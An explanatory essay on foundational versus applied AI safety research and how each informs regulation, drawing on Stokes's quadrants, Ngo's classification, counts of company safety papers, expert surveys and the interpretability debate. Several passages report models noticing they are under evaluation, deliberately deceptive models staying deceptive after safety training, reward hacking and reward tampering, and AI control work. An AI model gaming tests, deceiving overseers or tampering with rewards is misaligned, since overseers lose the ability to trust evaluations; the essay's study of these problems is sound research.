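# Foundational and applied AI safety research, and how each informs government regulation

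## What separates foundational from applied AI safety research

AI safety research is the technical study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm through misuse, malfunction, or their operators' loss of control. Most of it now concerns general-purpose systems, especially large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to produce new text and are used in products such as ChatGPT and Claude. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, limits the field to work "focused on making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". It groups that work by stage: assessing risks, building systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for the failures that still occur.

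Regulation means the binding rules governments set for people who build and use AI. Regulators are the public bodies that work out the details of those rules and enforce them. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises them. Regulators work alongside bodies that cannot fine anyone, such as standards organisations and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models. All of these bodies need to know what an AI system can do and how far to trust it, and they rely on safety researchers for much of this knowledge. Those researchers do two different kinds of work, foundational and applied.

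### Two aims

Foundational research seeks general understanding of AI systems, or of what anyone can be assured of about them. Applied research uses present knowledge to solve a specific safety problem in systems that exist or soon will. (Many writers say "basic" or "fundamental" where this account says foundational, and some say "theoretical", which is a bad choice for reasons that will come up shortly.)

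Applied projects often have to meet a model's release date. Researchers might have six weeks to find out whether the model would help a novice grow a pathogen. By contrast, a foundational project can run for years before anyone knows which systems its results will cover.

Applied and foundational research also have different standards of success. Applied work succeeds when it reduces the problem it targets, for example by getting a model to refuse more of the dangerous requests than it did before. This counts as success even if nobody knows why the fix worked, and the fix may well fail on the next model. Foundational work can succeed without making any system safer at the time. Its aim is a proof or prediction that holds for systems the researchers never examined, preferably with a statement of where it stops holding.

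Both definitions resemble older ones in science policy. The OECD's *Frascati Manual* (2015), which governments use when they count research spending, defines basic research as a search for new knowledge "without any particular application or use in view". The OECD's glossary to the same manual defines applied research as original investigation with a specific practical aim, so routine testing alone does not qualify. Taken literally, the definition of basic research would exclude nearly everything in AI safety, a field that exists because people worry about how AI will be used. An earlier edition, the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2002* (2002), allows basic research to be oriented towards a broad field with future applications as an explicit goal, and gives public nanotechnology programmes as an example. Most foundational AI safety research is basic in this looser sense.

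Three examples commonly stand on the foundational side.

- Agent foundations is the attempt to say mathematically what it is for something to have goals, hold beliefs and make choices, so that people could reason about agents more capable than themselves.
- Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics that suits neural networks, where many different settings of the internal numbers produce exactly the same behaviour. Textbook statistics charges a model with *d* adjustable numbers a complexity penalty of (*d*/2) log *n*, where *n* is the number of data points. Singular learning theory replaces *d*/2 with a quantity λ, never larger than *d*/2, that takes this redundancy into account.
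- Scaling laws are regularities in how a model's prediction error falls as its developers spend more computation on training. In the simplest form the error is *L* = *a* · *C*^(−*b*), with *C* the computation and *a* and *b* numbers fitted to data. If *b* were 0.05, ten times the computation would cut the error by about 11 per cent.

Applied safety research includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and black-box evaluations. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict their preferences. They then train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Black-box evaluations are structured tests in which testers send inputs to a system and grade its outputs without examining its internals.

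The split between foundational and applied research is a simplification, and it describes single projects much better than people, laboratories or whole fields. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network and how that produces its behaviour, includes many projects of both kinds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes interpretability programmes that develop ready-to-use safety measures from those that pursue complete mechanistic understanding, and presents the choice as dependent on the research objective, the available resources and the kinds of uncertainty that can be tolerated.

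### Three other lines that people take for this one

Both foundational and applied research can be theoretical or experimental. Research on scaling laws is experimental, since researchers train many models of different sizes, measure the error of each and fit a curve. It is still foundational because it aims to find a general regularity. The OECD's definition of basic research explicitly covers this case by describing it as "experimental or theoretical work". A proof that one particular collision-avoidance network will never issue a "climb" command under a listed set of conditions would be applied, because it solves one problem in one system, even though it might be as mathematical as anything in agent foundations.

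**Long-term and present risks.** Researchers who worry about future AI systems escaping human control and those who worry about biased or unaccountable systems in use today form largely separate communities. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) filtered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, first by safety and ethics keywords and then with a language model, and kept 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both. In the network of co-authors, 83.1 per cent of the links connected researchers in the same community, and 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two communities.

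Roytburg and Miller sorted papers by vocabulary and excluded preprints, so they missed work that researchers posted online but never took to a conference. Still, a gap that large is unlikely to be an artefact, and they checked it against randomly reshuffled networks.

The AI safety and AI ethics communities differ over which harms matter, but either can do foundational or applied research. Testing whether today's model would help someone build a biological weapon is applied research, even though the catastrophe it concerns has not happened. A well-known proof about fairness concerns systems already used in courts and banks, but it is foundational because it limits what anyone could promise about any such system. It shows that several natural measures of fairness cannot all hold at once, outside a few special cases, when the groups being compared have different underlying rates. Roytburg and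 Miller point out that the two communities also work on related technical problems, since transparency in ethics and interpretability in safety both deal with opaque models.

**Universities and companies.** The division between foundational work in universities and applied work in companies holds only partly in science generally, and less well in AI safety. The OECD observed in 2002 that basic research usually takes place in higher education and to some extent in government, though firms also do some when preparing for the next generation of a technology, such as fuel cells. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes its field, which includes some of the most ambitious attempts to explain neural networks, as highly influenced by private-sector teams. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, recalls that a 2026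 call for work on explaining AI decisions to put foundations ahead of ad hoc methods came from researchers in both academia and industry. Kelly (2024), then director of the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, put "fundamental" technical research in the institute's plan alongside the testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

An employer affects what a researcher can publish, which models' internals they can examine and how long they can wait for a result, but none of these determines what question a project is meant to answer.

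### Stokes's grid

All of this still places research on a single line from understanding to use. After the Second World War, the American science administrator Vannevar Bush argued that government should pay for basic research, implying that markets could support applied research. Policymakers came to picture a one-way flow in which scientists understand something first and engineers use it later. Issues in Science and Technology's *RIP: The Basic/Applied Research Dichotomy* gives the standard counterexample. James Watt built his steam engine before physicists had the laws of thermodynamics, and their work on thermodynamics drew heavily on the steam engine.

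The political scientist Donald Stokes, in his book *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), replaced the line with two separate questions. Does the work seek fundamental understanding? Does it seek a use? A project can answer yes to both, which makes four cells:

| | Does not seek use | Seeks use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Seeks understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr's model of the atom) | Use-inspired basic research (Louis Pasteur's work on microbes) |
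| **Does not seek understanding** | Unnamed | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison's inventions) |

Use-inspired basic research is Stokes's term for research that seeks fundamental understanding of a problem chosen for its practical importance. Pasteur, for example, wanted to know what microorganisms were and how they worked, and to prevent illness. Some research also fits the unnamed cell, which covers systematic work on particular things with neither a general explanation nor an application in view. Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, quotes Stokes's own example, the painstaking observation behind a field guide to North American birds.

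Sorting real AI safety work with the two questions turns up some surprises.

Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested Anthropic's model Claude 4.6 for signs that it was misaligned, or pursuing aims its developers did not intend. This work belongs in Edison's quadrant because the testers wanted to know whether one model was safe enough, not to develop a general theory of models. The Singapore Consensus reports that Apollo concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of actual alignment because the model so often remarked that it seemed to be under evaluation.

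Singular learning theory is about as close as AI safety gets to Bohr's quadrant, which covers basic research done without a practical use in mind. Its central results belong to statistics and would interest statisticians even if nobody worried about AI. A safety project that uses the theory to study when in training a network acquires a dangerous ability belongs in Pasteur's quadrant, which covers basic research motivated by a practical use.

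Agent foundations is the most abstract work in the field, and the old line would put it at the far "basic" end. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit most closely associated with it, took it up because of a practical fear about powerful AI. MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* names AI alignment as the institute's focus and mostly leaves to others the ethical question of what a powerful system should be used for. The answer to both of Stokes's questions is therefore yes, which puts agent foundations beside Pasteur. This placement also exposes a weakness in the grid, which records whether a use inspired the work but not how far off that use is, and the timing matters a great deal to a regulator with a deadline.

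Scaling laws are hard to place. They are general, which suggests Bohr, but developers also use them to decide how large a model to train, which suggests Edison, or Pasteur if the curve counts as understanding. People disagree about whether it does. One commenter on Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research* allows that scaling laws can be precise but denies that they are "gears-level", meaning that they record a trend without explaining the mechanism that produces it. On that view, they have something in common with the bird guide. Ngo lists "scaling" as engineering, though he presumably means making models bigger rather than measuring what happens when one does. It is probably best to treat measuring the curve as foundational and using it to plan as applied.

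Readers of Stokes disagree about whether he meant to recommend Pasteur's quadrant. Issues in Science and Technology presents him as arguing that science is at its best there. Klahr calls this a misreading, and he has the better evidence. Stokes drew no arrows pointing towards that corner, and a second, much less famous diagram in the book shows research moving between the categories in several directions. Pure applied work can lead to fundamental knowledge without anyone planning it. Apollo's difficulty is a small example of how this can start. A practical test runs into trouble because the model can detect tests, and researchers now study how and when models do this as a question in its own right.

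The sharper criticism in Issues in Science and Technology is that sorting research into basic and applied relies on what the researcher wanted at the time, which reveals little about how the work will turn out to be useful. For example, the team at Bell Labs, a corporate laboratory, had to invent the transistor to demonstrate the physical effect that won them a Nobel Prize, and both the device and the effect led to decades of further work. The essay proposes replacing "basic" and "applied" with "discovery" and "invention", each leading to the other over periods as long as fifty years. That is a fair account of the history, but it doesn't help much with a project that started last month, when only its aims are visible. A partial remedy is to classify a paper by the question it poses, which anyone can read, rather than by its author's private reasons.

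*Interpretability Should Prioritise Use-Inspired Basic Research for AI Safety* applies Stokes's term to AI safety and describes the hoped-for result as practical solutions that generalise, along with knowledge of where they should and should not work.

### Worst cases and the scientific approach

In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo discusses how to distinguish research that makes AI systems do what people intend ("alignment") from research that makes them more capable ("capabilities"). Ngo thinks the natural method, judging research by its effects, fails for three reasons. Effects are hard to foresee. For example, training from human feedback made language models more obedient and also better at carrying out tasks coherently. Researchers also cannot agree on which effects are good, because they disagree about which dangers are likely. Finally, most machine-learning research fits neither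 category because it improves performance on narrow tasks.

He proposes judging research by two traits instead. One is a focus on the worst case. Most machine learning tries to raise average performance, whereas the failures that matter for safety may be very rare and may appear mainly when a model calculates that nobody will notice. The other trait is a scientific approach, in the sense of trying to understand how something works where an engineer would try to get it working. Here Ngo adds a distinction from the history of psychology. Behaviourists in the mid-twentieth century held that only outward behaviour was open to scientific study; cognitivists insisted on studying the mental processes behind it. Ngo regards most machine-learning researchers as behaviourists about their models and would like more cognitivists. Put together, the traits give this table of central examples:

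| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Engineering** | Scaling | Training from human feedback | Adversarial robustness |
| **Behaviourist science** | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| **Cognitivist science** | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Adversarial robustness means hardening models against inputs crafted to make them fail. Scalable oversight covers ways for people to supervise AI work that they could not check unaided. AI control means designing safeguards that should hold even if the model is working against its operators. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the computation inside a network. Ngo counts research as alignment research to the extent that it lies near the bottom right, and as capabilities research to the extent that it lies near the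 top left.

The rows correspond roughly to the division between applied and foundational work, with engineering at the top and the search for underlying principles at the bottom. The columns, which separate the average case from the worst case, do not correspond to that division. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst case, but Ngo classes it as engineering because the best available defences are fairly hacky, despite a lot of rigorous research on the attacks. Concept-based interpretability looks inside models, yet it is in the average-case column. So a regulator who wants to prevent rare disasters has no reason to assume that the relevant research is all foundational, or that foundational research will be about rare disasters.

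The correspondence is loosest in the middle row, which lists AI control as a science, even though a team that builds and stress-tests safeguards for a model about to go into use is doing applied research by the definition above. Ngo says his placements are subjective. The commenter who objected to scaling laws would also replace the distinction between worst case and average case with one between robust and fragile methods. A fragile method is acceptable where people can tolerate failures and repair the system after each one, while a robust method is necessary where even one failure is too many. This version is arguably more useful for setting rules because it depends on how much damage a failure would do, which regulators in other industries already have to estimate.

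### How the division arose

Early AI safety research was mostly foundational because there was little to apply it to. Roytburg and Miller trace the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more intelligent than people when no existing system came close. Bostrom argued that the possible outcomes were so extreme that alignment work had to come first. Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, came to believe that any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable. These concerns led to philosophical and mathematical research. According to Ngo, MIRI kept its work on agent foundations secret for a time because it thought the results might help people build more capable AI.

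*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper of 2016, did much to change the style. It turned the general worry into five problems that machine-learning researchers could work on:

- negative side effects, where a system damages something its instructions did not mention;
- reward hacking, where it earns a high score without doing the task;
- scalable oversight;
- safe exploration, or learning by trial and error without a disastrous error;
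- robustness to distributional shift, meaning conditions that differ from those in training.

Researchers could study each of these on a small system in a laboratory. Roytburg and Miller see later work on alignment, control and interpretability as growing out of the agenda.

Large language models then gave applied researchers a product to work on. Training from human feedback helped companies make chatbots usable, so a technique with roots in safety research gained a commercial use. Once hundreds of millions of people were using these chatbots, the demand for tests and fixes no longer came only from researchers with theories about future AI.

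Governments added to that demand. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a standing review of the evidence. Its latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), has over 100 contributing experts and an advisory panel nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The United Kingdom and the United States also set up institutes to test frontier models. The US institute focused first on capabilities that could threaten national security. NIST, the US standards agency that housed it, nevertheless announced a founding vision for the institute that included the principle that AI safety depends on science.

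By 2026, evaluations of what models can do had become "almost ubiquitous", according to the Singapore Consensus, though their rigour varied greatly. Their results could determine whether a system that cost billions of dollars went on sale. The same document calls AI auditing an immature field. The field's open problems include the persistent gap between how models behave in tests and in real use, and models' growing ability to tell the two apart.

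## Why some researchers prefer foundational work

Some researchers think AI safety now puts too much effort into tests and fixes. They have several independent reasons. Many of these reasons, and much of the criticism, come up in McLean's interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 (*Big Picture AI Safety*, 2024).

### Knowledge that carries over

Suppose a developer finds by trial and error that a certain kind of training stops a model from lying, but nobody there knows why it works. The next model is larger, learns from different data and can use a web browser, and any of those changes might make the training fail. Someone who understood why the training worked could predict which changes would do so.

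RLHF, the training from human feedback behind most chatbots, illustrates the value of this understanding. Because researchers know that RLHF depends on people being able to judge a model's answers, they can predict problems on work too difficult for people to check, as *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) explains. The paper also reports that when researchers deliberately trained some models to be deceptive and then applied safety techniques to them, the models generally stayed deceptive.

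Richard Ngo, who favours science over engineering in safety research, told McLean that understanding of this kind could let people predict how the next frontier model will behave. (Neel Nanda and Leo Gao have since disagreed in print about how much understanding interpretability researchers should hold out for.)

Theories can also fail to carry over, as some in AI safety have. Early theorists pictured advanced AI as an agent that would reason its way to general intelligence from first principles. Jamie Bernardi, another of McLean's interviewees, pointed out that today's leading systems instead get most of their power from enormous amounts of training data. Nick Bostrom had warned against using reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to align a very capable AI, because the AI would learn to maximise the reward itself and then tamper with whatever supplies it. Alex Turner replied that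 some systems may behave this way, but that nothing in the method guarantees it. Two interviewees also criticised MIRI for relying on idealised agents such as AIXI, a mathematical description of a perfect learner that no real computer could run.

Evan Hubinger defended MIRI by arguing that theory was the best anyone could do at the time, because there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. That is a fair excuse for the theorists, but it doesn't make their theories more accurate. A better reply is that foundational research can be experimental, such as when it investigates why a fix works in an existing model. The theorists' record is a good reason to distrust theories about systems nobody can examine, but a much weaker reason to avoid experimental work of this kind.

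### What a passed test proves

Developers could simply retest every fix on every new model. But then everything depends on how much a passed test proves.

People currently judge a model safe mainly by looking for dangerous behaviour and not finding it. Delaney and colleagues think this is a poor basis for confidence because a model in public use will meet far more situations than its testers tried. They also raise the more speculative concern that a future system might behave well during tests in order to pass them, and compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars produced fewer emissions in official tests than on the road. Apollo Research had difficulty with a Claude model whose outputs kept mentioning that it was being tested, which suggests this concern is no longer very speculative.

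Running more tests of the same kind reduces the first problem slowly and may do nothing about the second. Testers lack a reason to believe that the cases they didn't try resemble the ones they did. Any such reason would have to come from a theory of how the system works, even a rough one.

Hubinger takes the strongest form of this view. He regards deception as the main danger to test for and thinks only mechanistic interpretability could rule it out entirely. He argues that researchers can keep adjusting the settings of a search procedure, and that this may hugely affect whether it produces a deceptive model, but that the effect is of little use if they can't tell whether each adjustment makes deception more or less likely.

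Other fields accept tests without a theory. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without agreeing on how it relieves pain, because experience and trials showed that it did. The comparison works fairly well for an AI model's ordinary mistakes but badly for deception, because a model, unlike a drug, may act differently when it is being tested. Developers also replace models with stronger versions every few months, so results from one model may not hold for the next.

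Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, had a more practical objection. She told McLean that black-box evaluations might provide up to 85 per cent of what people need, and that researchers were already making progress on them. Enthusiasts for interpretability hoped to reach 100 per cent, but they had made little progress and had no good definition of the goal. She doubted there was time to wait for breakthroughs.

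The 85 per cent is a figure of speech. The tests are well worth the effort if the other 15 per cent consists of occasional bad answers that a company can correct later, but if it includes the deceptive models, the tests have missed the cases that made people want strong assurance in the first place.

Theory is also least developed in the area where it could help most. Guaranteed Safe AI is a programme to build systems that come with a mathematical proof that their risk is below a set level. Delaney and colleagues note that such a proof is hard to construct for current neural networks because nobody understands their reasoning thoroughly enough. Researchers can therefore reasonably believe that strong assurance needs a theory and still expect to rely on tests for years.

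### Who else will pay for it

Another argument for foundational work is that AI companies have less reason to pay for it, because its returns are distant or uncertain. They can profit from applied research that improves a product or helps it get regulatory approval. If companies are going to fund that applied work anyway, other funders and researchers can add more by focusing on foundational work.

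To see what companies were doing, Delaney and colleagues collected papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They looked on the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers whose first author worked at one of the three. They found 80 papers and put each in the one category that fitted best. Because companies keep some research private, the researchers also judged how much reputation, regulation and usefulness to products would encourage companies to work in each category.

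| Category | Papers | Commercial incentive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Strong: makes models more helpful |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Indirect: attracts technical staff and may help with design |
| Robustness | 10 | Strong: allows use where failures are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Strong: governments increasingly require them |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Weak: remedies could make models less useful |
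| Honest AI | 3 | Strong: makes answers more reliable |
| Safety by design | 2 | Weak: speculative and long-term |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Moderate: also helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms (models built to show a bad trait) | 1 | Weak: may bring alarm and legal liability |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Mixed: useful, but blame for failures is unclear |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Weak: mainly allows wider deployment |

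The labels in the last column summarize about a page of discussion for each category. "Safety by design" covers agent foundations and Guaranteed Safe AI, so its two papers are the best evidence for the argument about money. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting this category, along with model organisms and multi-agent safety.

Much interpretability research is foundational and its commercial benefits are indirect, but it still accounted for about a quarter of the papers. Delaney and colleagues wondered whether this reflected the values and history of Anthropic, which wrote most of the interpretability papers, more than any general business incentive. If so, what a company's founders and staff care about can outweigh business incentives, at least for a while.

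A newer and larger count makes the argument look different. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a language model to pick out 1,178 safety and reliability papers from 9,439 generative AI papers dated January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. The researchers split credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to their share of its authors.

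Strauss and colleagues found that company research was increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release. But companies neglected research on what happens once people are using their products, much of which is also applied. Only 4 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and the universities' share was also low, at 6 per cent. Companies published 8 papers on misinformation, while universities published 53. On sycophancy, persuasion and similar effects on users, companies published 6 papers and universities 16, but none of the papers from either group covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

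Strauss and colleagues offer a partly commercial explanation. Companies hold the records of how their products behave, and those records might show bias or manipulation that someone could sue over. They also blame a preoccupation with catastrophic risk, which directs attention to the model and away from its use. Their keyword searches would have missed papers that used other words, and they didn't collect papers from Meta's own website, but the gap is still large for the most sensitive subjects.

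Together, the counts suggest that companies favour work that improves or clears a product before launch and avoid work that might embarrass them afterwards. The work they seem to avoid includes both foundational and applied research. Someone who wants to do what companies won't could choose agent foundations, but could just as well study how chatbots answer medical questions.

Published papers are also a poor guide to how companies spend their effort. In *how much of ai labs research is safety*, Finke had a language model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers, up to 2025. Safety's share seemed to be falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, though Finke warned that the link between his measurement and what he cared about was dubious. One commenter pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which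 Finke hadn't counted. Another objected that companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, so outsiders can't calculate safety's share of the total.

Even a perfect count would show only where there is room for more research, not whether the research is any good. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left that question aside. Companies are also not the only source of money. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put £59 million into a programme on Guaranteed Safe AI, and the British government also supports theoretical work through its Alignment Project.

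### Discoveries nobody planned

Ngo doesn't much like being asked how a piece of basic research will prevent a disaster. He told McLean that he could make up an answer but mostly tries not to. In his view, it is almost axiomatic that understanding helps in ways nobody can predict. The history of science, as he sees it, is full of failed plans and discoveries made by accident. Four of the 17 interviewees said in one way or another that better understanding of the problem was robustly useful.

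This is a good argument for doing some research without requiring it to have a practical use, but a poor one for any particular project, since the same could be said of every project. Applied work also leads to accidental discoveries, as the history of the steam engine shows. A funder choosing between two proposals needs further guidance. Ngo offered a little by citing Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, as an example of solid fundamental research, in contrast to some Open Philanthropy reports that he considered too high-level to be robust.

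Unplanned discoveries may also be harmful, and researchers may be no better at foreseeing the harms than the benefits. One obvious risk is that developers will use a better understanding of AI to build more powerful systems sooner. McLean had this worry when he began his interviews, but by the end he was persuaded that more understanding is good on average.

Cotra uses an analogy in which cars are driving through fog across a landscape with heaps of gold, scattered spikes and a cliff at the end. Clearing the fog will make the drivers speed up to reach the gold, but she would clear it anyway because they are already heading for the spikes and the cliff. The analogy assumes that drivers who can see the cliff will turn. It is less reassuring if several drivers are racing and each thinks the cliff is further away than the gold.

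### Fit and freedom

Some of the preference is practical rather than a judgment about which research is more valuable. People trained in pure mathematics may be much better at proving theorems than at running experiments on language models, as David Manheim argues in his defence of mathematical work on AI safety. Moving them to machine learning would help the field less than their numbers suggest. A commenter on his defence added that mathematical work needs far less programming and computing power.

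Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, is suspicious of this sort of reasoning. She told McLean that people in AI safety had talked themselves into believing that the best way to save the world was the work they already found fun. She meant technical research in general, as opposed to politics and public outreach, but her criticism applies especially to the puzzles researchers enjoy most. It doesn't show that those puzzles are useless, but a researcher's enjoyment is a reason to expect persistence and perhaps good work, not evidence that the topic matters.

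Academic freedom is another reason, though it is more a reason to work at a university than to do foundational research. Three of McLean's interviewees thought the safety community was too close to the leading AI companies. Staff at these companies may have a stake in their employer's success, and contracts limit what they can say about their employer, in some cases for life. Finke says safety researchers he knows at DeepMind have complained about getting resources and permission to publish.

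University researchers usually can't see how people use a company's products, and foundational questions can appeal to them partly because the work doesn't require that access. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability suits academics because it doesn't require the largest models and lends itself to publication. So when academics do more of it, that may reflect what they are able to do as much as what they think is most important.

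### Whether there is enough time

The most serious objection to long-term theory is that it may arrive too late. Manheim attributes this view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, once the best-known advocate of agent foundations. MIRI moved away from agent foundations, and Delaney and colleagues report that the institute had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

Manheim thinks it is premature to give up on agent foundations. He accepts that this research is unlikely to make AI safe within a few years and that it would be foolish to neglect more urgent work. He argues for continuing both.

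Mathematical research can be useful before it is complete. Many experiments on current models investigate problems that theorists identified years earlier, and theoretical arguments have also influenced policy discussions. Estimates of the time left before advanced AI arrives are uncertain, and a longer wait would give theory more chance to pay off. A short wait would defeat the case for foundational work only if laws and agreements failed to slow AI down or limit its use, so that safety depended on an immediate and complete technical solution.

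He also argues that methods adequate for roughly human-level AI won't be adequate for systems far beyond that level. Human oversight, limited deployment and approximate alignment might be enough for a decade or, optimistically, two. Theorists could use that time, and would make more progress by the end of it if they had started early.

That last argument now looks the weakest. It depends on a long interval between human-level AI and something much more capable, and many researchers expect a short one. Four of McLean's interviewees thought a very fast transition was likely once AI could do AI research, while one thought it was unlikely. Cotra guessed that the transition would take between several months and a couple of years. Developers have since begun to hand AI systems a substantial part of their research, so the interval may already be shrinking.

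Forecasters still disagree widely about when human-level AI will arrive. In 2024, McLean quoted median forecasts of 2031 and 2032 from two prediction websites and 2047 from a large survey of researchers. Fast progress since then has strengthened the objection to a project that needs twenty years, but it has not shown that less time than that remains.

The same progress might also speed up theorists' work. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues noted that an AI system had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they still thought automated research was a long way off in most fields. That judgement quickly became outdated. AI systems now produce research mathematics, so theorists in 2026 have help that Manheim didn't anticipate when making his argument in 2023.

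Whether the help is enough depends on what else it speeds up. Suppose a theory needs *W* years of work at the old pace, and dangerous AI is *T* years away at the old pace. If AI makes the theory advance *s* times faster and AI development *c* times faster, the theory is ready in time only if

*W*/*s* < *T*/*c*, or equivalently *W*/*T* < *s*/*c*.

If a theory needs twenty more years of research and only ten remain, that research must speed up by more than twice as much as AI development does to finish in time. If both go ten times faster, the theory will need two years when only one remains, so it will still be late.

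Manheim said he didn't expect language models to help theoretical safety work more than they helped people build more capable AI. He would have preferred a pause on more capable models.

AI systems may be easier to rely on for mathematics than for most other research, because software can check a formal proof line by line. People can then trust the proof without trusting the system that produced it. But proof is often the smaller part of agent foundations. The hardest task is to find definitions of goals and agency that fit real systems, and checking a proof doesn't show whether its definitions fit.

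The time objection also applies to less foundational work than people sometimes suppose. Hubinger defended MIRI's old theory, but told McLean that the best work now was all empirical because the models had become so much better to experiment on. He was comparing theory with experiment, and experiments can be foundational too. An experiment on why models deceive can take three months. The case against starting a twenty-year programme in pure theory is strong, though the low cost of mathematics and Manheim's point about specialists still support keeping a small one going. Neither side has given much reason to stop looking for general explanations in current models.

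### What researchers say when asked

Researchers don't show a clear preference for foundational work when asked about their priorities. In interviews, McLean asked researchers which research direction would reduce existential risk the most. Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular answer, with six in favour and two against. Black-box evaluations and research to help govern AI had four supporters each. Nine interviewees thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments about risk, and four made a similar complaint about its research, mostly its past research. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the people most likely to defend theory were missing. Because the interviews were open-ended, some interviewees may also have held views they didn't mention.

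A larger survey seems at first to favour applied work decisively. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical research between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 did so. About half of those who described themselves were academics. Respondents chose areas from a list of 105, ideally ones they knew well, and gave each chosen area two scores from 1 to 5.

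Importance meant how much solving an area's problems would reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25.

O'Brien and colleagues concluded that experts preferred practical evaluation to theory. Six of the ten highest-ranked research areas were about improving evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Traditional machine-learning theory, including work on why very large networks learn as well as they do, ranked near the bottom.

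But the area with the highest score, 21.25, was the study of how new abilities emerge as models grow and how to forecast them. O'Brien and colleagues group it with evaluation, but it is largely foundational by the definition used for scaling laws, because it aims to find general regularities. Its perfect 5 for importance came from only three people. Another area, understanding how language models reason and where their reasoning fails, also scored 5 for importance, again from three people, but only 3.5 for tractability. Respondents seem to have thought this kind of understanding very valuable but doubted that $10 million and two years would produce much of it.

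O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of tractability puts long-term research at a disadvantage. A ten-year programme could be the most valuable on the list and still score badly. They also recruited mainly people who had written leading papers in each area, and because the answers were anonymous, they couldn't check whether respondents had favoured their own subjects.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* draws on more people. Its organisers circulated a draft to a steering committee and all conference participants, then revised it over several rounds to find points of broad agreement. This is a sensible way to write a shared agenda, but it isn't a survey, so it doesn't show how many participants would put foundational work first.

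None of these exercises asked researchers to choose between foundational and applied work using shared definitions, so no good measure of the preference exists. A useful survey would have to ask about several budgets and time limits, because someone with two years and someone with twenty could reasonably give opposite answers.

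## The dispute over interpretability research

In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped pursuing complete explanations of neural networks. The same month Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended that goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao thanked Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, for commenting on his drafts, so the two sides probably understand each other's positions. They know the same experiments but disagree about what to do next.

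### Taking a network apart

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates these lists through a stack of layers. Within these layers, attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and blocks known as MLPs transform the information at each position. Anyone who has the model's files can read every one of these numbers, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

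Researchers first look for units that mean something. Single neurons are the obvious candidates, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. So researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each correspond to one concept, such as French text or a person's name. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite each list of activations *x* as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

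*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is the direction for one feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature in the text. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to |*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + … + |*f*ₙ|. The penalty pushes most of the *f*s to zero. Training does not guarantee that the remaining features make sense to a person. Researchers read the texts on which a feature is strongest and guess what it stands for.

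Researchers then try to find the circuit for a behaviour, the set of components that together produce it. In a well-known 2022 study, a model given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" correctly continued with "Mary". Roughly speaking, some attention heads detected that John appeared twice, others suppressed his name, and a third group copied the remaining name.

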